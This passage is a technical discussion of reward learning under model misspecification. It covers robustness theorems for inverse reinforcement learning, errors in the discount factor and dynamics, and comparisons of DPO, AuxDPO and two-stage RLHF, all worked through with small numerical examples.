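Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that moves no reward by more than ε. If g describes how the person actually behaves, this means the person must always behave exactly as f predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The condition is sufficient because the learner then infers a reward that ranks policies in the same way as t(R*), and t(R*) is within ε of the true reward R*.

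There is no limit on how much t may change a reward R through shaping, redistribution and scaling. Any other change may be at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of c(R), or about 2ε times that length when ε is small. This constant comes from the longer paper by Skalse and Abate, which corrects the 2024 conference version, where the constant was half as large.

For rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the length of c(R) is 2.16, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of 0.43. Suppose a person always chooses as if the second option were worth 0.4 more than it is. The learner infers 3, 2.4 and 0, which is only 0.07 from the truth. But the condition has to hold for every reward, and the same bias causes a larger error when the rewards are closer together. If the true rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the learner infers 0.3, 0.6 and 0 and wrongly ranks the second option first. A bias is therefore tolerable only if it shrinks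 in proportion to the differences between the rewards.

### Small changes in behaviour

This problem with low stakes leads to a more general negative result. Suppose g always produces a policy within a small distance δ of the one f produces. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

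An example with two options shows why. With β = 1, a person who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, but their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. A tiny error in the model, or the noise in a finite sample, can therefore lead us to infer one person's reward from the other's behaviour.

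In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof shows a problem only for rewards that leave a person almost indifferent, and that such rewards may be unlikely. They also show that excluding rewards below a minimum size does not rule these cases out, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as we like without strengthening any preference.

The repair works better if the minimum applies to c(R), from which shaping has already been removed. If A and B are known to differ by at least 0.5, a person with β = 1 chooses the better option at least 62% of the time, so the observed frequency would have to be wrong by more than 12 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference.

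With three or more options, c(R) also needs a maximum. Whether the rewards are 30, 20 and 0 or 30, 0 and 20, the person chooses the first option more than 99.99% of the time, so her behaviour gives almost no reliable evidence about the other two. If c(R) is neither too small nor too large, rewards that are far apart produce noticeably different policies, and small enough perturbations do little harm. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the person has very weak preferences or almost never makes mistakes.

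### The wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to infer a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. Their 2024 paper shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly right discount factor can fail to give a similar reward, contrary to what they had presumed. If behaviour is unaffected by shaping and actions influence what happens next, any error in the discount factor rules out a guarantee for every ε below 0.5.

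One example has three states: a start, a stopover and an end. From the start, a person can go straight to the end for a reward of 0, or go through the stopover, earning *a* on the first step and *b* on the second. With a discount factor of γ, the stopover route is worth *a* + γ*b*. In this example, the person's discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.9.

| Reward on first step, second step | Value of the stopover with γ = 0.95 | Value of the stopover with γ = 0.9 |
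|---|---|---|
| −19, 20 | 0 | −1 |
| 19, −20 | 0 | +1 |
| −18, 20 | +1 | 0 |
| 18, −20 | −1 | 0 |

A person with either reward in the top two rows is indifferent and takes the stopover half the time. From this, the learner infers a reward that makes the stopover worth 0 when γ is 0.9, such as either of those in the bottom two rows.

If the developer then optimises with a discount factor of 0.9, the inferred reward implies indifference. Under the true reward, the stopover is worth either −1 or +1, and the data don't determine which. These two possibilities are at a distance of 1 from each other, so any single answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them, which is where the theorem's threshold comes from. If the developer optimises with 0.95, the two rewards the learner might have inferred lead to opposite routes, although the person doesn't care which route is taken.

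The proof works however close the two discount factors are, but it needs larger rewards as they get closer. Confusing 0.9 with 0.9001 produces the same error of 1 only if the second step is worth 10,000 and the first almost exactly offsets it. If no step can be worth more than 20, confusing 0.9 with 0.901 changes the value of the stopover by at most 0.02. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee over all possible rewards, but it is much less worrying if large gains followed by equally large losses are implausible.

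Even a modest error about timing can matter after optimisation. A learner that assumes people ignore the future will explain a visit to an intermediate goal by assigning that goal a reward, although the person may value it only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake in a small environment. Reaching the final goal earns a reward of M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything again. If the learned reward also gives M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays there.

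For example, if each trip to the final goal takes 100 steps, the agent earns an average of about M/100 per step, a fifth of what it gets for staying put. An error worth 5% of the main reward is enough to stop the agent from ever reaching the final goal. Potential shaping with the right discount factor would not have this effect, because the agent would lose the bonus when it left.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong temperature

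Errors in the transition probabilities, which describe how actions change the world, have similar consequences. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour is unaffected by redistribution, any such error means that no guarantee holds for any ε below 0.5.

They illustrate this with a person walking on a grid. The ground is slippery, so a step to the right moves the person right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. The learner wrongly assumes the ground is firm. One reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for a move straight right, 2 for a diagonal move to the right, and the opposite amounts for moves to the left. On slippery ground, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so they lead to identical behaviour. On firm ground, the first favours going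 right and the second favours going left.

Here too, a smaller error requires more extreme rewards. If the learner's probability of slipping is off by one percentage point, the rewards for slipping and not slipping must differ by 200 to produce the same reversal.

An error in the temperature parameter β is harmless under the STARC distance, which ignores scale. For example, assuming β = 1 when the truth is β = 2 only doubles every inferred difference. An error in the MCE model's weight on randomness is harmless for the same reason. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that these are the only errors in the two models with which the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies exactly right.

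β must be the same everywhere, because a learner that assumes a constant β can otherwise misjudge how large one reward difference is relative to another. Suppose a person faces two decisions equally often, the better option is worth 1 more in each, and she uses β = 1 for the first decision and β = 3 for the second. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 1 and 3. Under the inferred reward, a mistake in the second decision is three times as bad as one in the first, although the two are equally bad.

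The learner still identifies the best choice in each decision in this example, which illustrates a more encouraging theorem from the same paper. If the learned reward only needs to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works for anyone who takes every action with positive probability and takes the best ones most often. For example, someone with rewards of 3, 2 and 0 might choose the three options 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. The learner wrongly concludes that the third option is better than the second, but correctly identifies the first as the best.

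Even the result on temperature concerns only rankings, since doubling every reward difference does change the policy that RLHF produces.

### A bound when the likelihood has a single peak

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and error in the behavioural model by KL divergence. They assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the behavioural model were correct.

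The first result is negative. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any data set there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This happens even though the data set consists of the actions to which the person gives the highest probability density.

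In their example, actions lie between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 makes low actions more rewarding, and θ near 1 makes high actions more rewarding. The person's true θ is close to 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval of actions next to 1. The learner sees her take a single action at 1 and infers that θ is about 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide and her density there is a billion times what the model predicts, she chooses from it less than one time in a thousand. The KL divergence between her behavior and the model's predictions is only about 0.01, because the model's predictions are accurate for almost everything else she does.

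Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to occur at exactly the observed actions. The data set is also unrepresentative, because a long record of the same person's behaviour would consist almost entirely of actions outside the interval and would lead to the right estimate of θ.

The positive result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0 and so has a single peak. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for the true reward.

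With unlimited data, we can see why from the expected log-loss. At the true parameter θ*, the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any prediction could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred parameter θ̃ has a lower loss than θ*, but it can improve on θ* by at most that amount. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c, θ* must also be worse than θ̃ by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Combining the two gives

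‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL.

Suppose a person chooses between two options whose true difference in reward is 1. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she takes the better one 73% of the time, but she takes it 70% of the time. The learner therefore infers a difference of 0.85, an error of 0.15. If the difference is known to lie between −3 and 3, then c is 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.33. If it is only known to lie between −10 and 10, then c is about 0.00005 and the bound is about 10, which is almost useless. The likelihood is nearly flat where choices are nearly certain, so c is large only if the person makes mistakes fairly often.

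Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For discount factors γ̃ (assumed) and γ* (true), |A| actions and rewards of at most R_max, the bound is

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)].

The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 4.4. A bound that large on the divergence would hold even if the person always took an action that the model gives a probability of about 1%.

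Strong log-concavity is also hard to verify. Hong and colleagues motivate the condition with the example that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch to vanilla. But they also describe a simple grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, and not in between. Someone who often moves up could have a low or a high parameter, and a slight error in the model might decide which one the learner picks. They report that many natural biases in their experiments satisfied the condition, but warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

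### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this analysis: squared distance does not measure whether two rewards lead to similar behaviour, data rarely identify a single reward, and Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

The disagreement about distance is clearest for the person who prefers A to B by 0.01. If a small error leads the learner to infer a preference for B by 0.01, the parameter is off by 0.02, which Hong and colleagues would count as a tiny error, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends on how the inferred reward is used.

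If the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty of weight 1 and equal reference probabilities, A's probability changes from 50.25% to 49.75%, a difference nobody will notice. An optimiser that always takes the higher-rated option will choose B every time. Each mistake lowers the true reward by only 0.01, but 10,000 mistakes lower it by 100. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a new environment can amplify small disagreements between rewards, and that they cannot bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment. Their theorem therefore gives a guarantee about the parameters, but is not enough on its own to give one about behaviour.

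The objection about uniqueness seems the most serious. The stopover example shows that identifiability isn't a separate matter, though Hong and colleagues set it aside as one. The wrong discount factor did so much damage only because behaviour didn't determine the rewards of the two steps. If the data or the reward class had fixed one of them, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor would have had a limited effect.

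Skalse and Abate prove worst-case guarantees, so a single pair of rewards can invalidate one, even if that pair is implausible. To relax this, they suggest requiring robustness only on a set of plausible rewards. If the true reward lies in that set with 99% probability, the learner always picks from the set when it can, and the model is ε-robust on the set, then the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with at least 99% probability. Skalse and Abate's negative results may not hold on a smaller set. For instance, if only one transition can have a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

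However, all of these results assume that the true reward belongs to the permitted set, so they do not cover the learner whose model included clarity but not accuracy. Shrinking the set makes that kind of failure more likely. This happened with the courier's toll, where a reward that depended only on the state fitted her behaviour at the depot perfectly but gave the wrong prediction at the toll-free warehouse.

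## Proofs about language models used as reward classes

In the earlier example, somebody wrote down the learner's reward class, which included clarity but not accuracy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, so it can learn only the rewards that some setting of the model's parameters expresses. If the true reward is not one of these, the reward class is misspecified, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve.

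### From the penalised objective to DPO

Take a single prompt, and write π_ref for the reference policy and τ for the weight of the KL penalty. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

where y is a response. Now define a target policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

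r(y) = τ × log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ × log Z,

and substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ × log Z − τ × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. A developer who can choose any policy chooses π*.

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, put the expression for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model. Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels, and the probability that A beats B becomes

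σ(τ × log[π*(A) / π_ref(A)] − τ × log[π*(B) / π_ref(B)]).

The formula no longer contains the reward, only policies. DPO replaces π* with the language model π_θ and picks the parameters θ that make the observed comparisons most probable. The quantity τ × log[π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward.

That replacement is the step that requires a policy that can take any form. If no θ produces π*, the formula still holds for π*, but the language model cannot match it. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains π* for every bounded reward, and they note that even the derivation of DPO needs this assumption. Without it, RLHF with an accurate reward model selects the available policy with the smallest KL(π, π*), while DPO selects the one that best predicts the comparisons.

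### A thin surface of rewards

A reward function for a language model is a list of m numbers, one for each possible pair of prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so m is far larger than the number of parameters d, even for a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one list of implicit rewards, so the lists from all settings form a surface of at most d dimensions in a space of m dimensions.

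Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. With unlimited labels, it picks the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n_AB × KL(p_AB, p_AB(θ)),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, n_AB is how often people compared A with B, p_AB is the true probability that A wins and p_AB(θ) is the model's. This is the pseudo-true parameter again, so the counts matter only if the true reward lies off the surface.

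A random reward function would almost certainly lie off the surface, but human preferences are not random, and a pretrained model may already represent many of the distinctions people care about. The proof does not estimate how far the true reward is from the surface, so judging the harm requires examples and experiments.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the harm with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It starts at t = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. Raising t makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

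Their paper proves that DPO can go wrong here without giving figures, but the example is small enough to solve. With a penalty weight of 1, the implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, up to a constant. Each pair of responses then calls for a different t:

- Response 1 beats response 3 by a true difference of 1, and the model's difference is t, so a perfect fit needs t = 1.
- Response 1 loses to response 2 by 1, and the model's difference is 2t, so a perfect fit needs t = −0.5.
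- Response 2 beats response 3 by 2, and the model's difference is −t, so a perfect fit needs t = −2.

DPO compromises between the three. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives

2n₁₂ × [σ(2t) − 0.27] + n₁₃ × [σ(t) − 0.73] + n₂₃ × [σ(t) − 0.12] = 0,

where n₁₂ is the number of comparisons between responses 1 and 2, and so on. The table shows the solutions for several sets of counts.

| Comparisons | t | Expected reward | Expected reward minus penalty |
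|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 1 against 3, 100 times as often as each other pair | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 against 2, 100 times as often as each other pair | −0.50 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 2 against 3, 100 times as often as each other pair | −1.90 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| True reward optimised within the class | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

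In the third row, training makes the model worse. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 10%, and that of the second-best rises to 64%. Better optimisation would not help, since t = 0.91 already minimises the loss. Training also makes the model worse at ratios well below 100. The expected reward drops below 1 whenever t is positive, which happens once people compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each other pair.

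In the fifth row, DPO's policy has a higher expected reward than the best policy in the class, but it is so far from the reference policy that the penalty outweighs the gain.

The limited policy class lowers the highest expected reward a developer can reach with any method. With the same penalty, an unrestricted policy would reach 1.58, while the best policy in the class reaches 1.42. DPO's further loss comes from how it selects a policy within the class.

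Gopalan and colleagues use the example to show that good coverage is not sufficient for DPO to work. This corrects a 2024 account by Song and colleagues, who argued that DPO needs good coverage, meaning that no policy in the class makes any response much more likely than the reference policy does. In the example, the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, so no policy can make one more than three times as likely, but DPO still fails.

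### Why two-stage RLHF behaves differently

In two-stage RLHF, an unrestricted reward model recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0 up to a constant, however uneven the counts are, provided the comparisons connect all three responses. The second stage then gives t = −1.00. The resulting policy's expected reward cannot be lower than the starting policy's, which is 1. The starting policy has no penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well after the penalty must have an expected reward of at least 1.

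Gopalan and colleagues explain the difference by looking at heavy penalties, which keep the policy close to its starting parameters θ₀. Write s(y) for the score, the derivative of log π_ref(y) with respect to the parameter. For a small move, the expected reward changes by g × (θ − θ₀), where

g = Σ π_ref(y) × r(y) × s(y),

and the KL divergence is approximately ½ × F × (θ − θ₀)², where F = Σ π_ref(y) × s(y)². The best move is therefore

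θ − θ₀ = g / (τ × F).

With many parameters, F is a matrix (the Fisher information), and dividing by F becomes multiplying by its inverse. This is a natural gradient step, which measures the size of a move by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. In the example, the scores are 1, −1 and 0, so g is −1/3, F is 2/3 and the step is −0.5/τ.

The reward enters this formula only through g. Two reward functions therefore lead to the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

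Σ π_ref(y) × δ(y) × s(y) = 0.

The differences that satisfy this condition form a null space, which divides all reward functions into equivalence classes. In the example, we can add the same amount to responses 1 and 2, and any amount to response 3. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are therefore equivalent to −0.5, 0.5 and 0, although response 3 ranks above response 1 only in the second list. This difference in ranking doesn't affect the policy when it moves only slightly from t = 0.

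Each class contains exactly one reward function that the policy can express, if we treat the surface as flat near the starting point. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this function is the smallest member of the class when each response is weighted by its reference probability, which makes it the weighted least-squares fit to the true reward. So RLHF also acts on an approximation that the policy can express, but the weights come from the reference policy instead of the comparison counts used in DPO.

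The two methods nearly agree when both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and the differences in reward are small, because the logistic curve is then almost straight over the relevant range and DPO's projection becomes the same weighted least-squares fit. For example, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 and equal counts, DPO gives t = −0.05, which matches the natural gradient step. As long as the counts are equal, DPO in this example moves towards the better of responses 1 and 2 whatever the three rewards are.

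The reversal in the third row therefore depends on where the pairs come from. In their general setup, Gopalan and colleagues assume that both responses come from the reference policy. That would make the three counts equal in this example, but they drop the assumption here. Dropping it seems reasonable, because developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses or choose pairs that are easy to judge. But it makes the proof a stronger argument against DPO on reused data than against DPO on fresh samples from the model being trained.

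### Adding variables in the null space

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) for each response to the implicit reward when predicting comparisons. The variables must lie in the null space, so they can change the predictions without changing the policy that RLHF would choose. Together, θ and δ can express any reward function, so the best fit is exact and, with unlimited data, the comparison counts no longer affect the result. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps the policy.

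In the example, the exact fit is t = −0.5 with δ equal to 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding δ gives back 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is 1.20 for every set of counts in the table. The constraint on δ is essential because if δ could take any value, it could account for every comparison by itself, and the data would provide no information about t.

A real model has too many possible responses to give each one its own variable, so the practical version uses two variables per comparison, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. It estimates the null-space condition from the responses in the data set. The developer can enforce the condition exactly when there are few trainable parameters, but for large models, the developer penalizes violations in each batch instead.

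AuxDPO's expected reward of 1.20 is still well below the 1.42 that the class allows. By the theorem, AuxDPO finds the RLHF policy to within any chosen error if the penalty is heavy enough, but a weight of 1 is not heavy enough here. With a weight of 10, AuxDPO gives t = −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053. But the guarantee is tightest when training hardly changes the model. At this weight neither policy has moved far, and their expected rewards are 1.017 and 1.018.

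The theorem does not apply to the much lighter penalties, such as 0.1, that developers often use. With such a penalty, AuxDPO still does well in the example, with an expected reward of 1.99 compared with 2.00 for RLHF. DPO with the counts from the third row puts almost all its probability on response 1 and has an expected reward of 1.00. Another three-response example, from Shi and colleagues, is less favourable to AuxDPO.

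### Which class is too small

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the reward class, the policy class, both or neither is too small. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods find the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
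| **Reward class is too small** | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF may not | Either may do better, and they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

Their example for the upper right cell uses the same one-parameter policy, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Comparing response 1 with response 3 raises t, and comparing response 2 with response 3 lowers it by the same amount. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO therefore stays at t = 0 and still gives response 3 a third of the probability. RLHF can move t in either direction, because a large t of either sign makes response 3 rare. With a penalty weight of 0.1, RLHF's expected reward minus the penalty is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

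AuxDPO would not help here. The rewards 1, 1 and 0 lie entirely in the null space, so the auxiliary variables fit all the comparisons and t stays at 0. This is correct when the penalty weight is above 1/3, because moving would then add more penalty than reward. Below 1/3, the best policy is too far from the starting point for any analysis of small steps to find it.

Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current model's responses during training, but this does not necessarily help either. Shi and colleagues prove that in a version of this example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO still returns the uniform policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it imitate RLHF.

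The example for the lower left cell swaps the restrictions. The policy can now take any form, but the reward class requires response 3's reward to be the average of the other two. The best fit to the true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 is then a constant, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO recovers the true reward differences and splits nearly all the probability between the two good responses. With a penalty weight of 0.1, DPO scores 0.96 and RLHF scores 0.67.

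When the reward class and the policy class are both too small but express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO fit the same function to the same data and end with the same policy. Online DPO can then beat both. In an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and a limit on t, ordinary DPO gives the best response a probability of 59%, and online DPO gives it 87%.

If one class is larger than the other, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which enlarging the reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO. The added reward function predicts the comparisons better than any other in the class but exaggerates the differences in reward, so RLHF's second stage moves the policy too far from the reference policy. The resulting loss is only about five millionths of a point. The example rules out a theorem that RLHF always does better than DPO when it has the larger reward class,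 but it is not evidence of a practical problem.

Which cell describes a real system is an empirical question. A reward model much smaller than the policy suggests the lower row, and a policy with most of its parameters frozen suggests the right-hand column. Shi and colleagues also treat a shortage of comparisons as a kind of misspecification, because an imprecise reward model causes errors in the second stage in much the same way as a restricted one.

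### What a policy must know about unfinished answers

A policy may need a larger class than a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model used as a policy generates the answer one token at a time, so it has to favour openings that tend to lead to good answers.

Shi and colleagues express this with a value q for each token, given everything before it. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by e^(q/τ) and rescales. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished answer. For an earlier token, it is

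q = τ × log E[e^(q′/τ)],

where q′ is the value of the next token and the average is over the reference policy's choices of that token.

Suppose answers have two words, and the reward is 1 if the second word is correct and 0 otherwise. A reward model needs only the second word. Suppose also that the reference policy opens with "Yes" or "Well" equally often, and continues correctly 90% of the time after "Yes" and 10% of the time after "Well". With a penalty weight of 1, the values of the two openings are log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 and log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16. The best policy therefore opens with "Yes" 68% of the time, even though the reward does not depend directly on the first word.

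The policy has to encode such a value for every opening, and the values depend on how the reference policy behaves as well as on the reward. If the reference policy were equally accurate after both words, the best policy would not favor either one, even though the reward model would be the same. A policy class can therefore be too small to contain the best policy for a reward that a modest reward model represents exactly.

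The same mixing can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order k × log d / n, while the error of any estimator of the DPO policy is at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these differ by a factor of about 14. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because the values of the first token depend on many features.

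The proof uses a quite special construction in which answers have two tokens, the second repeats the first in all the comparisons, and the learner already knows how the second token affects the reward. The reward learner with the fast rate would also have to search over subsets of features, which is generally impractical. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(k × log d / n), but their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is larger than about d². For n that large, the practical learner's guarantee is no better than DPO's minimum error. The theorem therefore shows that DPO does worse than an ideal reward learner, but leaves open whether DPO also does worse than one that developers could run.

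### More parameters than comparisons

One objection is that large language models have enough parameters to fit all the preference data. A data set may contain 60,000 comparisons, while the model has billions of parameters and can fit every one of them. If the fit is perfect, there seems to be no need to trade accuracy on some comparisons for accuracy on others, so the counts shouldn't matter.

The objection is partly right. The projection theorem concerns the population loss, which uses the true probability that A beats B. Real data sets usually have only one label per pair. If the model can fit all the labels, the loss has no minimum, as when A wins every comparison, so the theorem does not apply and the final policy depends on when training stops. With many labels per pair, a flexible enough model would match all the observed probabilities at once, and uneven counts would then do no harm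 on the compared pairs.

But the fit gives no information about the other responses. Gopalan and colleagues consider a model with many more parameters than comparisons and many more possible responses than parameters. We can imitate this with the three responses by comparing only responses 1 and 3, which leaves one parameter and one pair. Setting t = 1 fits that pair perfectly. Yet the probability of response 2, which nobody has judged, falls from 33% to 9%, because the parameter that raises the probability of response 1 also lowers that of response 2. The expected reward is 0.85, about the same as with the uneven counts.

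The error here comes from both non-identifiability and misspecification. The comparisons do not determine the reward of response 2, and the policy class implies a wrong value for it. A separate reward model would not necessarily do better, since it also has no information about response 2. If it gave response 2 a reward of 0, RLHF would choose t = 0.6 and earn 0.87. The proofs that favour RLHF assume that the first stage recovers the true reward, and this assumption fails when the comparisons leave out most of the responses that matter.

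Having many parameters also affects AuxDPO. With n comparisons there are 2n auxiliary variables, and the null-space condition imposes one equation for each of the d parameters. If d is at least 2n and the scores of the responses are linearly independent, the only exact solution sets every auxiliary variable to zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The version for large models only penalises violations of the condition, so its auxiliary variables can still be nonzero. Any improvement over DPO in that setting may then come from these violations, which the theorem does not cover.

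### A claim of conditional equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference policy instead of the policy class. They argue that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the policy that RLHF would choose gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log[π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)] > −(reward difference) / τ.

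Suppose the reference policy chooses between two responses and gives the better one a probability of 1%. With a reward difference of 1 and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective raises this to only 2.7%, so the condition fails.

DPO nevertheless gives the same answer when it is trained on the true preference probabilities. People choose the better response 73% of the time, DPO fits an implicit reward difference of 1, and the resulting policy also gives the better response 2.7% of the time. According to an appendix to the paper, the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds. The proof that the methods diverge when the condition fails labels each pair in one direction only, so DPO can always lower its loss by favouring the preferred response more strongly. The same argument works when the condition holds. The proof therefore shows a difference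 between training on a finite set of labels and minimising the population loss, and the condition on the reference policy does not determine whether the methods are equivalent.

The paper is more convincing about what happens during training. DPO's loss falls whenever the model gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the rejected one than the reference policy did, even if the rejected response is still more likely. The factor scaling each pair's gradient also shrinks as the pair's implicit reward difference grows. If the reference policy's log ratio of preferred to rejected is −47 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely, and training may well stop before then.

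Yang and colleagues report that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a data set used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. The log ratios have a standard deviation of about 47, but much of this variation may reflect response length more than quality, because the ratios compare the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every additional token. The average reward difference in their calculation is only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that people chose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The scores were probably not on the scale that the condition requires, and larger differences would make the condition fail less often.

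The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a margin to the DPO loss to make the model favour the preferred response outright. This changes the objective instead of restoring the equivalence with RLHF, though a developer might reasonably want the change if the reference policy is poor. But the guarantee covers every labelled pair and assumes that each label correctly identifies the better response. If two judges disagree about the same pair, no policy can satisfy both labels.

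## Proofs about preferences that no reward function fits

A reward function gives each response a single number, and comparing these numbers cannot produce some patterns of preference, however many parameters the model has.

### Log-odds around a triangle

The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the probability that a response wins divided by the probability that it loses. Under Bradley–Terry they equal the difference in reward, so for any three responses they must sum to zero:

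[r(1) − r(2)] + [r(2) − r(3)] + [r(3) − r(1)] = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, some reward function reproduces all the preferences. We can construct it by choosing any response as a baseline and setting each response's reward to its log-odds against that baseline. Wills and colleagues call the sum around a triangle its curl.

In the earlier example of a consistent ranking that no reward fits, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, each 73% of the time. All three log-odds are 1, and the log-odds of 3 over 1 are −1, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit has reward gaps of 0.685, 0.685 and 1.37. It predicts 66%, 66% and 80%, and more data would not correct these predictions.

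These preferences also satisfy what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than a consistent ranking. Response 1 beats 3 at least as often as 1 beats 2 or 2 beats 3. Replacing the logistic function with another strictly increasing curve would not make the preferences fit, because equal percentages would still imply equal reward gaps, while the gap between 1 and 3 has to be the sum of the other two. The restriction becomes more severe as responses are added. With ten responses, Bradley–Terry has only nine free parameters to fit 45 pairwise probabilities.

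### How much error a larger model can remove

Wills and colleagues measure the misfit across a whole data set by averaging the squared curl over three responses drawn independently. They call this average the triangle-curl. If the three responses in the example are equally likely, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. The curl is zero if any two draws are the same, so the triangle-curl is 2/9, or about 0.22.

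Their bound concerns excess loss, which is the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. With high probability, the excess loss is at most

class error + (triangle-curl / 24) + sampling error.

A larger network can remove the class error but can increase the sampling error, which shrinks with more comparisons. The middle term depends only on people's preferences and on which responses they compare. In the example, it is 0.0093, and the best fit has an actual excess loss of 0.0074.

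Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, however large the network. In the example, δ = 0.2 gives a bound of 0.0015.

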